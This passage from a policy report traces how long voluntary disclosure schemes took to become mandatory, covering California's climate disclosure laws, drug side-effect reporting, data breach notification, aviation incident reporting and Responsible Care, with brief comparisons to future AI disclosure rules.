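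CARB responded by announcing that climate-risk reports were voluntary for the time being. By April 2026 more than 145 companies had filed one anyway, and Dewey found that roughly half of them appeared to be disclosing climate risks publicly for the first time. So the law prompted some new disclosure even while nobody could enforce it, though the companies that filed were only about 5 percent of those the court thought SB 261 covered.

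SB 253's first deadline moved from 30 June 2026 to 10 August, and then to 10 November. CARB was still changing its proposed regulation in late July, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). The Ninth Circuit issued its ruling on 9 November, the day before the reports were due.

The outcome depended on what kind of speech each law required. Courts are more lenient toward laws that require "commercial speech", which here meant factual information relevant to investment. Such a law must directly advance a substantial state interest. Laws that compel other speech must usually pass strict scrutiny, which means they must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling state interest.

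The Scope 1 and 2 reporting requirement passed the easier test. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court compared emissions figures to product warnings for investors and credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory reporting. Those studies therefore helped the requirement survive.

The court thought Scope 3 reporting probably fails because it concerns the conduct of other businesses and is too weakly linked to investors' decisions. It thought SB 261 probably fails too, because it asks for predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that less burdensome methods would not work, and the court named voluntary reporting as one of those methods, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions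 Disclosures in Place* (2026). A voluntary scheme can therefore give a court a reason to block a mandate, even though it can also supply the mandate's text. Similar arguments are likely to arise over AI disclosure laws.

The ruling is preliminary and decides what California may enforce while the lawsuit continues. One of the three judges dissented in part. The district court must now decide whether SB 253 can stand without its Scope 3 provision. If it cannot, the requirement to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions may also fall, even though companies have just filed their first reports. ExxonMobil has brought a separate First Amendment challenge.

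### The dates for each spell

| Companies and information | Start | Enactment | Application | First enforcement | Years from start to enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US facilities, emissions | 1995 | December 2007; EPA rule September 2009 | 1 January 2010 | Not established | 12 |
| California facilities, emissions | About 2002 | September 2006 | 2009, for 2008 emissions | Not established | 4 |
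| UK listed companies, Scopes 1 and 2 | About 2002 | August 2013 | Years ending on or after 30 September 2013 | Not established | 11 |
| UK largest companies, climate risk | June 2017 | January 2022 | Years starting on or after 6 April 2022 | Not established | 4.5 |
| US listed companies, emissions and climate risk | About 2002 | Rule adopted 6 March 2024, suspended 4 April 2024 | Never | None | More than 24, still running |
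| Large companies in California, Scopes 1 and 2 | About 2002 | 7 October 2023 | 10 November 2026 | Not established | 21 |

The last two rows overlap, because many of the same companies were answering the same CDP questionnaire. Counting them as independent cases would give CDP too much weight. California's figure of 21 years is provisional because the courts are still deciding whether to uphold SB 253. Enforcement may take longer, since CARB has said it will be lenient in the first year with companies that report in good faith.

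## How long did reporting of drug side effects take to become mandatory?

The US Congress required drug manufacturers to report side effects in 1962, about eight years after the government began collecting voluntary reports. Doctors usually see side effects first, but neither the United States nor Britain has generally required them to report. Reporting by American doctors has been voluntary for about 72 years, longer than the 68 years it took for listed companies' accounts to become mandatory.

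### How manufacturers came under the duty

Companies test a new drug on too few people to find every danger before it goes on sale. Kessler (1993), in *Introducing MEDWatch*, put the usual number at several hundred to several thousand patients. If a reaction affects one user in 5,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 45 percent chance of including at least one case. Regulators therefore need reports from ordinary medical practice.

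The American system grew out of one such reaction. In 1952 a nationwide FDA investigation linked the antibiotic chloramphenicol to nearly 180 cases of often deadly blood disease. At about the same time, the American Medical Association (AMA) set up a registry of blood disorders. In 1954, according to an FDA timeline, the agency enlisted hospital pharmacists and medical record librarians in a voluntary reporting programme, which the AMA later joined.

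Other accounts date the system's start later. The trade magazine PharmTech gives 1955. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, gives 1960 in *FDA Can Further Improve Its Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting System* (1982). The dates may mark different stages, from hospital pilots to a permanent system. This section counts from 1954, when outside groups could first take part.

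The registry and the voluntary programme did not stop chloramphenicol's maker from overselling it. *A History of Adverse Drug Experiences* (Waxman, 2003) cites a 1961 Senate report that found the company's sales staff had promoted the drug for a broad range of uses and misrepresented official warnings about it.

Senator Estes Kefauver introduced a bill to tighten control of the drug industry and lower drug prices. *Orphans in the Market* reports that the bill lacked support in the Senate until the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in more than 40 countries, was also taken by pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe limb deformities in their babies. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the FDA, withheld approval. After the disaster, Congress passed a heavily revised version of Kefauver's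 bill, which became law on 10 October 1962 as the *Drug Amendments of 1962*.

The thalidomide scare explains when reporting became mandatory better than it explains what companies had to report. The FDA had never approved the drug, so the scare did not come from a failure to report side effects after approval. The Act is best known for requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective before selling them, and the reporting duty was a less prominent part of it.

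Under that duty, a company with an approved drug had to keep records of clinical experience that it "received or otherwise obtained", and send the FDA the reports that regulations required. Inspectors could check and copy the records. If a company repeatedly or deliberately failed to report, the government could withdraw the drug's approval. Failing to report also became a prohibited act under federal drug law and could be prosecuted. In 1984 SmithKline Beckman pleaded guilty to failing to report liver damage linked to Selacryn, its blood-pressure drug.

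### The products left out

The 1962 duty covered antibiotics and drugs with an approved application. Regulators and Congress took another 44 years to extend it to most other medicines:

- In 1986 the FDA added prescription drugs sold without an approved application, many of them older products.
- In 1994 the FDA added biological products, such as vaccines and blood products.
- In 2006 Congress added dietary supplements and the non-prescription drugs that companies may sell without individual approval.

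President Bush signed the last of these measures, the Dietary Supplement and Nonprescription Drug Consumer Protection Act, on 22 December 2006. It took effect a year later. Companies must pass on reports of serious events within 15 business days. They must also print an address or telephone number on the label so that customers know where to report.

### What starts the clock

Suppose a patient takes a new drug whose label mentions hepatitis, and then dies of hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue. The case reaches the regulator only if several people act:

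1. A doctor, or the patient's family, has to suspect the drug. Kessler, who ran the FDA in 1993, wrote that doctors often attribute an unexpected outcome to the disease they are treating.
2. The doctor can then tell the manufacturer, the FDA, both or neither.
3. If the manufacturer hears of the case, its legal duty begins. It must decide whether the reaction was serious and whether it was unexpected.
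4. If it was both, the company must send a report within 15 days. Otherwise the case can usually wait for the next periodic report.
5. FDA staff judge how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction, and whether to change the label, warn doctors or withdraw the drug.

The requirement that a reaction be both serious and unexpected dates from 1985. Before then, according to FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*, companies had 15 working days to report every unexpected reaction, however minor. The agency had proposed to allow 30 working days for almost all reactions and keep 15 only for fatal or life-threatening ones missing from the label. Critics replied that companies and the agency would waste time on trivial, familiar reactions.

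The final rule reserved the short deadline for reactions that were both serious and unexpected, since these reports were the most likely to reveal a new danger. A reaction was serious if it was life-threatening or permanently disabling, or if it required a hospital stay or prescription drugs. Deaths, birth defects, cancers and overdoses always counted as serious. A reaction was unexpected if the label did not list it, or listed only something milder or less specific. The liver death in the example therefore qualifies, even though the label mentions hepatitis.

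Neither test requires the company to establish that the drug caused the harm. The company looks at what happened to the patient and compares it with the label, and an inspector can later do the same. Deadlines for reporting AI incidents also need a trigger that a firm can apply before it knows the cause.

The 1985 rule also required a 15-day report when a known serious reaction became significantly more frequent. The company had to decide what counted as significant, allowing for changes in how many people were taking the drug. The FDA stopped requiring these reports in June 1997.

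Some commenters in 1985 wanted fatal and life-threatening reactions reported immediately, within a day, or within a week. The FDA refused because it expected many incomplete reports that would "clog up the system with useless information". It later shortened the limit from 15 working days to 15 calendar days, effective April 1998.

Prompt reporting helps only if the reports reach the people who monitor side effects. GAO traced 2,182 reports that manufacturers had sent the FDA about 21 drugs. Only 58 percent had reached the division that monitored side effects, and only 44 percent were in its database. The 244 database reports that GAO sampled had taken nearly five months on average to get there. Seventeen had taken at least a year, and the division considered all 17 serious. The missing reports included two cases of aplastic anaemia, the often fatal blood disease associated with chloramphenicol.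 The FDA changed how it routed reports in 1981, after GAO pointed out the problem.

### Why doctors remained volunteers

*Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* (2023) notes that reporting is still voluntary for American doctors and patients. In Britain, doctors report suspected reactions through the Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 in response to thalidomide. Their reporting is also voluntary, but drug companies are legally required to report.

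The 1962 Act shows that Congress was wary of imposing on doctors. It required regulators to have "due regard for the professional ethics of the medical profession". It also stated that nothing in its provision on drug trials required the doctors running them to report directly to the government. Companies would collect the doctors' information instead.

There were also practical reasons to make companies report rather than doctors, although Congress did not set them out in the Act. The FDA can threaten a company's right to sell its drug, but doctors are licensed by the states. Doctors also far outnumbered drug companies, with about 429,000 practising by the time of GAO's report. A duty on doctors would have been hard to enforce as well, because a doctor who suspects a drug and does nothing may leave no record of the suspicion, whereas an inspector can compare a company's complaint files with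 the reports it submitted.

An AMA official told GAO that the forms took doctors too long to fill out, and that fear of legal consequences was probably the most important obstacle to reporting. A mandate could make some doctors less willing to write down their suspicions if a report might help a patient sue.

Governments can still require doctors and hospitals to report. American law requires health providers to report certain events after specified vaccines, and health care facilities to report certain events involving medical devices. France has required doctors to report some drug reactions since 1984, and Canada has required hospitals to report serious ones since December 2019. The American and Canadian rules limit the duty to listed events or to institutions, which are easier to supervise than individual doctors.

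Regulators have mostly tried to make voluntary reporting easier. The FDA paid some hospitals to report until 1972. Private hospitals supplied 6,380 of the reports it entered in 1970, but only 73 in 1980. Many of the hospital reports had described minor reactions that the agency already knew about, so the loss of useful information was smaller than the drop in reports. Britain had more success when it put a slip of yellow paper into doctors' prescription pads in 1976 as a reminder. Reporting rose substantially and stayed higher, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Postmarketing Surveillance of Prescription Drugs* (1982).

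### How much goes unreported

The best-known estimate of under-reporting comes from a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries (Hazell and Shakir, 2006). The studies compared the number of voluntary reports with the number of reactions found, or expected, from closer monitoring of patients in hospitals and general practice. *Why are there deadly drugs?* reports that the median under-reporting rate was 94 percent.

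Some of the studies behind that figure counted minor and familiar reactions, so it does not mean that regulators miss 94 percent of what they need to know. But when Hazell and Shakir looked only at studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85 percent. An American study that Kessler cites found that only about 1 percent of serious events reached the FDA.

Newer evidence suggests that reporting varies widely by setting. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (2022) describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4 percent of the 674 episodes it found over six years appeared in the national reporting system. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 72 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. Part of that gap may arise because the Australian figure covers a single centre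 and the Canadian figure a whole country.

A survey of Finnish health professionals helps separate two causes of under-reporting: failing to report a suspected reaction and failing to notice one. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* (2022), 50 of 132 respondents said they had not always reported the reactions they suspected. Fifty-five had never reported a reaction, and 43 of those said they would have if they had noticed one, which implies that they never had. A legal duty might lead people to report more of the reactions they notice, but it can do little about reactions that nobody recognises.

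Manufacturers can report only the reactions they hear about, and they depend on doctors to volunteer that information. If 100 patients suffer a reaction and doctors report six of the cases, a company that obeys the law can pass on about six, plus any it hears of from patients, medical journals or its own studies. Kessler stressed that manufacturers rely on voluntary reporting by health professionals just as the FDA does, so the system was less mandatory than it appears from the manufacturers' 82 percent share of reports in the FDA's database in 1980.

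Reports of a small fraction of cases can still reveal a danger. Doctors' reports led the FDA to discover that the antihistamine terfenadine could disturb the heart's rhythm when taken with certain other medicines. Reports are less likely to reveal a danger when the harm resembles ordinary illness. Practolol, a British heart drug, caused rashes, eye damage and sometimes death, but nobody identified the pattern for more than four years, even though the Yellow Card scheme was already running.

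### The dates for each spell

| Who reports | Start | Enactment | Application | First enforcement | Years from start to enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US makers of approved drugs | 1954 | 10 October 1962 | 1 May 1963 | By 1984 | 8 |
| US makers of non-prescription drugs without individual approval | 1962 | 22 December 2006 | 22 December 2007 | Not established | 44 |
| US makers of dietary supplements | 1993 | 22 December 2006 | 22 December 2007 | Not established | 13 |
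| US doctors, most drug reactions | 1954 | None | None | None | 72, still running |
| UK doctors | 1964 | None | None | None | 62, still running |

The eight-year figure does not fully fit the definition of conversion, because hospitals and doctors made the voluntary reports in the 1950s, while the mandate applied to companies. Starting from GAO's date of 1960 would cut the figure to two years. The 44 years for non-prescription drugs are how long their exemption from the 1962 Act lasted, and that exemption was much like the one for over-the-counter shares. The count for supplements starts with the launch of MEDWatch, an FDA programme whose form let health professionals report problems with supplements as well as drugs.

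The doctors' spells are censored, meaning that their reporting was still voluntary when the observation period ended. These spells also differ from the others because doctors report on products that someone else makes. They are therefore a better guide to how long reporting by outside observers stays voluntary than to how long a company can keep quiet about its own product.

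## How long did notification of data breaches take to become mandatory?

Less than six months after a hacker broke into California's state payroll records, the state passed a law requiring organisations to tell people about thefts of their personal data. No organised voluntary scheme came first. By 2018 all fifty states had similar laws, but Congress has never passed a general one.

Companies can report a data breach to customers, who can then cancel a card or watch for fraud; to investors, who can reassess the company; and to a government agency, which can warn other likely targets. American law treats these audiences separately, and notifying each one took a different length of time to become mandatory.

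### California acts before any scheme exists

In April 2002 a hacker broke into a system holding the names, Social Security numbers and salaries of more than 260,000 state employees, according to InformationWeek. The Los Angeles Times' *Hackers Break Into State Personnel Computers* reported that the governor was among them, and the law firm Littler says state legislators were too. The breach went unreported for several weeks after it was detected. A memo by Morgenstern (2002), the state's personnel director, suggests that letters were due to reach employees' homes by 19 June.

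The bill that became the law was introduced on 12 February, before the breach, and had passed the Senate by 32 votes to none by 11 April, according to Plural Policy, which tracks legislation. It included a duty to disclose breaches by June, when the Investment Company Institute (2002), a trade body for investment funds, wrote to the bill's author to oppose it. The institute predicted that the duty would cost Californians millions of dollars a year without reducing identity theft.

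California's governor signed *SB 1386* on 25 September 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2003. The law applied to state agencies and to anyone doing business in California who held computerised personal data.

Chance played a large part. In a draft of *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti quote Joe Simitian, the legislator behind a companion bill. Simitian traced the law to a string of accidents, including a spelling error, a news story on page three and the personal experiences of 120 legislators.

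Dye's account of why firms stay silent may explain why no voluntary scheme had emerged. At any given time most companies have no breach to report, so customers have little reason to treat silence as bad news. A company that reports a breach therefore looks worse than one that hides a breach. There was little sign of an organised effort by companies to advertise a promise to notify customers, although some critics of the laws thought the market would solve the problem this way.

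### Why a list of voluntary schemes misses such cases

A study of how long voluntary schemes took to become law would miss California's breach law, which did not begin as a voluntary scheme. Such a study leaves out the fastest cases, so it overestimates how long mandates take.

Suppose five problems come to public attention, and laws requiring disclosure follow after 1, 2, 10, 20 and 30 years. If an industry needs three years to organise a voluntary scheme, the first two laws pass before any scheme exists, so only the last three cases make the list. The average wait is 12.6 years for all five laws, but 20 years for those three. Their average is still 17 years when measured from the start of each scheme.

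Adding California's law only partly corrects the list, which also omits risks that have produced neither a voluntary scheme nor a law. Adding only the quick laws would make mandates seem to arrive faster than they do. A better list would start from the risks themselves, but it is hard to say when a risk arose or which risks to include.

### From one state to fifty

For two years no other state's law took effect, though large data thefts continued. In *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, Skinner lists several from early 2003, including the theft of eight million credit card numbers from a processing centre in Nebraska, but argues that California's law was not yet a suitable model for national legislation.

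A much smaller breach changed this in February 2005. ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold personal information for background checks, told about 35,000 Californians that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had obtained their records. It wrote only to Californians at first because only California required it to. Officials in other states demanded that their residents be notified too, and the company eventually notified about 163,000 people nationwide.

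Hamilton (2025) counts almost twenty states that passed laws that year, and attributes this to a marked increase in breaches, several involving millions of records. Part of that increase was probably in reporting because, as Romanosky and colleagues point out, many breaches enter the statistics only once a law forces companies to disclose them. By requiring disclosure, California's law had helped create the scandal that persuaded other states to pass similar laws.

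The table counts states by the year their laws took effect. The figures up to 2009 come from Romanosky and colleagues.

| Year laws took effect | New states | Total | Years since California's enactment in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2004 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2005 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| 2006 | 19 | 28 | 4 |
| 2007 | 8 | 36 | 5 |
| 2008 | 6 | 42 | 6 |
| 2009 | 3 | 45 | 7 |
| 2011 | 1 | 46 | 9 |
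| 2014 | 1 | 47 | 12 |
| 2017 | 1 | 48 | 15 |
| 2018 | 2 | 50 | 16 |

The largest jump is in 2006 rather than 2005 because signed laws took about five months on average to take effect. Some of the laws counted in 2006 may also have taken effect in late 2005, since the researchers moved certain laws into the next half-year for their analysis. Alabama was the last state to pass a law, on 28 March 2018, a week after South Dakota, according to Quarles' *One Is the Loneliest Number*.

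More than half the states had a breach notification law in effect about four years after California enacted the first one, and 45 had one after seven years. The last five took almost nine more years. These figures will be a useful comparison for state AI laws.

Imitation seems to explain the order in which states acted better than local need does. Romanosky and colleagues found that states with more identity theft did not pass laws sooner or move bills through their legislatures faster. They cite Walker, who argued in 1969 that legislators are wary of a new kind of law until they can point to other states that have adopted it. Once they can, even weak demands become hard to resist, he argued. A 2009 item in Senator Joe Simitian's *News Room* describes the other states' laws as largely based on California's.

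The copies were not exact. At least 25 states required notice whenever an outsider had probably acquired the data, while others required it only if harm to consumers was likely. Maximum fines ranged from $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas to $500,000 in Florida, and many states set no maximum. Hamilton found that 35 states had since amended their laws, and that 17 had a fixed deadline for notifying people, although only five had started with one.

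### Did the laws reduce identity theft?

Because states adopted the laws at different times, Romanosky and colleagues could test whether the laws worked. They used identity theft complaints from victims to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. For each half-year, they compared the change in complaints in states that had adopted a law with the change in states that had not. They allowed for lasting differences between states, national trends, unemployment, income, population, other fraud, and related laws on credit reports.

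The published paper found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1 percent, according to its abstract. The draft estimated 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. The result is encouraging but fragile. A different version of the calculation, based on thefts per 100,000 people, gave about 4 percent and was only marginally significant. The team's earlier conference paper, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008), found no statistically significant effect, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*

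It is also unclear whether the 6.1 percent fall is in all identity theft or only in thefts caused by breaches. It looks like a fall in the total, because the draft's calculations used all reported identity theft. The paper gives a range for the share of known cases caused by breaches, with a top figure of 35 percent. If that figure applied to all thefts, a 6.1 percent fall in the total would mean a fall of about 17 percent in thefts caused by breaches.

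The estimate may be lower than the true effect for two reasons. A company that improves its security because of one state's law also protects customers in states without a law, which narrows the difference between the states. Notices may also prompt more victims to complain. The researchers tried to allow for this by counting newspaper stories about identity theft, and their results held.

There are good reasons to expect a modest effect, though. Notification can help only if people act on a notice or companies improve their security to avoid sending one. Fewer than 10 percent of the people in the ChoicePoint case accepted the company's offer of free credit monitoring. ChoicePoint survived its $26 million in fines and fees. Stricter laws did not reduce identity theft more than weaker ones did.

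### Listed companies

Investors had to wait longer than Californian consumers for a rule specifically requiring companies to tell them about breaches. In October 2011, SEC staff issued guidance on disclosing cyber risks and incidents. No existing rule mentioned cybersecurity, but the staff said companies' general duties to disclose important risks could cover it. The SEC had taken the same approach to climate change a year earlier.

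The commissioners adopted a specific rule on 26 July 2023, almost 12 years after the guidance. A company must now disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. The four days run from that decision rather than from the discovery of the incident, but the company must not delay the decision unreasonably. Unlike the climate rule, this one went into effect, and most companies had to comply from 18 December 2023.

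Disclosure before 2023 was only partly voluntary. In April 2018, the company formerly known as Yahoo agreed to pay $35 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors by not disclosing a huge 2014 data breach. The SEC relied on existing securities law, so the 2023 rule made a vague duty specific more than it created a new one.

### Critical infrastructure

In May 1998, President Clinton issued a directive that encouraged industries such as banking, electricity and telecommunications to set up information sharing and analysis centres. Members could warn one another and the government about attacks and weaknesses. The federal government relied mainly on such voluntary cooperation for more than two decades, though some industries became subject to their own reporting requirements.

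Congress changed course in March 2022 by passing the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to two attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, spies hid malicious code in widely used network software. In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which then shut down a major fuel pipeline. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, less than three weeks before the president signed the act, added urgency.

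Companies will have to report a serious incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The duty begins before anyone has established the cause, as it does with side effects of drugs.

More than four years later, these duties still do not apply. The act left CISA to decide which companies and incidents to cover. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final version. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that many comments asked for a narrower scope, less burden and a closer fit with other federal reporting rules. A shutdown of CISA's parent department also disrupted the schedule.

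The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. In September, the national cyber director said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting it around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). In the meantime, Mascellino writes, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, which encourages everyone else to report voluntarily.

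The voluntary phase lasted 24 years if it ended when the act was passed, the end point used in the greenhouse gas case. If it ends only with a final rule, it has lasted more than 28 years so far. The act's passage works less well as an end point here because the agency has taken so long to turn the act into requirements for companies.

Companies will probably keep sharing information voluntarily alongside the mandate, since they can usefully share warnings about attacks that have not yet harmed them. In November 2026, infrastructure operators asked Congress for a ten-year renewal of the law that supports such sharing (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

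### Why Congress never passed a general consumer law

Senator Dianne Feinstein of California introduced a national notification bill in 2003. It would have left California's law in place but stopped other states from passing similar ones, according to CRN's *Hacker Bill Would Require Disclosure*. Unlike California's law, it did not let consumers sue a company that failed to notify them. A leading privacy group still called it "a really important step forward", since people in other states had no right to be notified.

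The ChoicePoint breach led to more bills and at least four congressional hearings in 2005. The House passed a bill in December 2009, but the Senate did not. President Obama proposed a national standard in 2015, and a House committee approved a separate bill that year, but neither became law.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, was a central obstacle to a federal notification law. Businesses wanted a single national rule because the customer's state of residence determines which law applies, so a shop in Oregon that loses data on customers in twenty states must follow twenty laws. Consumer groups and state officials wanted a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. In 2015, 47 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress not to override state laws.

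It was hard to find a compromise on a federal law. When a laptop holding customers' Social Security numbers is stolen and there is no sign of misuse, some states require the company to notify those customers, while others require it only if harm is likely. If a federal law overrode state laws and required notice only where harm was likely, people in the stricter states would lose a right. If it required notice in every such case, businesses would face a heavier duty in the more lenient states. If it left state laws alone, businesses would have another rule to follow instead of a single one.

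Each new state law made preemption a bigger obstacle to a federal law. In 2003 preemption would have taken little protection away from consumers, because only California had a law and Feinstein's bill would have left that law in place. By 2018 every state had a law that could be preempted, and a federal law would have given notification rights to few people who lacked them. Saniuk-Heinig, Forbes and Scanlon describe the 54 laws of the states, the District of Columbia and three territories as, in effect, a nationwide mandate with variations. There is now a similar dispute over preempting state AI laws.

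Hamilton still argues for a federal law, partly because small companies struggle to follow so many rules. Hamilton also found that states passed more breach laws under divided party control, and suggests that Congress is also more likely to act when divided. But that count does not show that divided states acted faster, and control in Washington has been divided for about half the years since 2003.

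Congress has been more willing to legislate for particular industries. In 2009, for example, it required health providers and insurers to notify patients of breaches.

### Europe moves from one industry to all

European countries followed the American states after a few years. Romanosky and colleagues note that in 2007 a British parliamentary committee ranked a breach notification law among the most important steps Britain could take for internet security.

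The European Union began with telecoms. A November 2009 directive required telephone and internet providers to report personal data breaches to a national authority, and to tell customers if a breach was likely to harm them. Member states had until May 2011 to put this into national law.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted on 27 April 2016, extended the duty to almost every organisation that handles personal data. Since 25 May 2018, organisations have had to notify a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. They must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

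The EU therefore reached general coverage in the same year as the American states, but with one rule for every member country. It had no EU-wide voluntary scheme beforehand, though Britain's data protection regulator had asked organisations since about 2008 to report serious breaches voluntarily. For British organisations outside telecoms, that makes a voluntary phase of about eight years.

### The dates for each spell

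| Who must notify whom | Start | Enactment | Application | First enforcement | Years from start to enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations in California, the people affected | No organised scheme | 25 September 2002 | 1 July 2003 | Not established | 0 |
| US listed companies, investors | October 2011 | 26 July 2023 | 18 December 2023; June 2024 for smaller companies | Not established | 12 |
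| US critical infrastructure, CISA | May 1998 | March 2022 | Not yet | None | 24 |
| US businesses generally, consumers, under federal law | No organised scheme; first bill 2003 | None | None | None | 23 since the first bill |
| EU telecoms providers, regulators and customers | No EU-wide scheme | November 2009 | May 2011 | Not established | 0 |
| EU organisations generally, regulators and the people affected | November 2009 | 27 April 2016 | 25 May 2018 | By December 2020 | 6 |

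A zero means that no organised voluntary scheme preceded the mandate, though breaches may have been a problem for some time before it. The six years for EU organisations is how long they were not covered by a duty that already applied to telecoms, much like the exemption for American over-the-counter companies. The enforcement date is when Ireland fined Twitter for late notification, but smaller cases may have come earlier.

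Most American businesses came under state notification laws within a few years of 2003, so the 23 years without a federal consumer law should not count as 23 years of voluntary disclosure.

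## Which voluntary schemes stayed voluntary, and which became mandatory fast?

Company accounts, greenhouse gases, drug side effects and data breaches are well-known cases partly because governments eventually passed laws about them. A scheme that never leads to a law is easier to overlook because it leaves fewer court cases and histories.

Suppose ten schemes start in the same year. Four become mandatory, after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, and the other six are still voluntary after 40. At the outset, each scheme had only a 40 percent chance of becoming mandatory within 40 years, but someone who studies only the four that did will conclude that a mandate takes 12.5 years on average.

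Estimating a fair base rate requires choosing cases by what was visible when they started, then following them to whatever outcome they reached. Nanomaterials and automated vehicles come close, because in both fields government agencies asked firms working on a new technology to report voluntarily before anyone knew whether a mandate would follow. But aviation incident reporting and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme are well known for having stayed voluntary, so they show that very long voluntary phases happen, but not how often.

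### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

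The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme in May 1975. But the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, so it asked NASA, which had no such power, to run the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, according to NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*. It takes reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others.

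NASA removes names from the reports and destroys the originals, and the FAA may not ask who sent them. People who file reports also get limited immunity. Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above the assigned altitude and the FAA finds out from radar. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they reported the mistake to NASA within ten days. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the exceptions, which include deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

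The FAA's deputy administrator had to fight for this immunity inside the agency. Connell, a former director of the scheme, told the pilots' association AOPA that he wanted it "really strong to get people to talk about what's going on". The scheme received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, when the total passed two million.

A duty to report would be hard to enforce, as with doctors' reports of side effects, because many of the mistakes leave no evidence beyond the reporter's memory. A duty without immunity would also give pilots a reason to keep quiet.

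The number of reports shows that protecting people who report works, but it does not show that mandatory reporting would fail. Since November 2015, the European Union has required pilots and air traffic controllers to report listed types of incident, while limiting punishment for honest mistakes. In the United States, aircraft operators must also notify federal investigators of accidents and some serious incidents, so the voluntary scheme mainly covers less serious events.

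### Responsible Care

The chemical industry organised a scheme for a different reason, its worsening public reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Favourable opinion of American chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with local communities.

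The association required all its members to adopt the programme, but it was voluntary for everyone else. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association. The programme did not require anyone outside to check those results, and the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet its requirements.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the programme reduced their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

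Members improved more slowly than non-members on this measure. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but that test relied on only the few firms that joined or left during the period. In a second comparison, the industry cut emissions faster after 1990 than before, but almost all the acceleration came from non-members, whose annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members.

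These results don't prove that Responsible Care made companies worse. Members were larger and dirtier than average to begin with, and they may have reported their emissions more carefully. The study also didn't measure the programme's other aims, such as preparing for emergencies. But it found no sign that membership sped up improvement. King and Lenox suggest that the programme worked as a "smoke screen", making good and bad performers look alike.

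The test was possible only because federal law had required facilities to report toxic emissions since 1987. Testing whether AI developers that make voluntary commitments behave better than those that do not would also require data on both groups.

The industry later tightened its rules. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party checks. Federal rules on chemical accidents partly overlap with Responsible Care, but no law has made the whole scheme compulsory.

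### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterials contain particles between 1 and 100 nanometres across, at least 800 times narrower than a human hair. The small size can make a familiar substance stronger or more reactive, and possibly more toxic. In the mid-2000s regulators knew little about which nanomaterials companies were using. Defra (2006), the British environment ministry, said this made it hard to judge whether existing rules were adequate.

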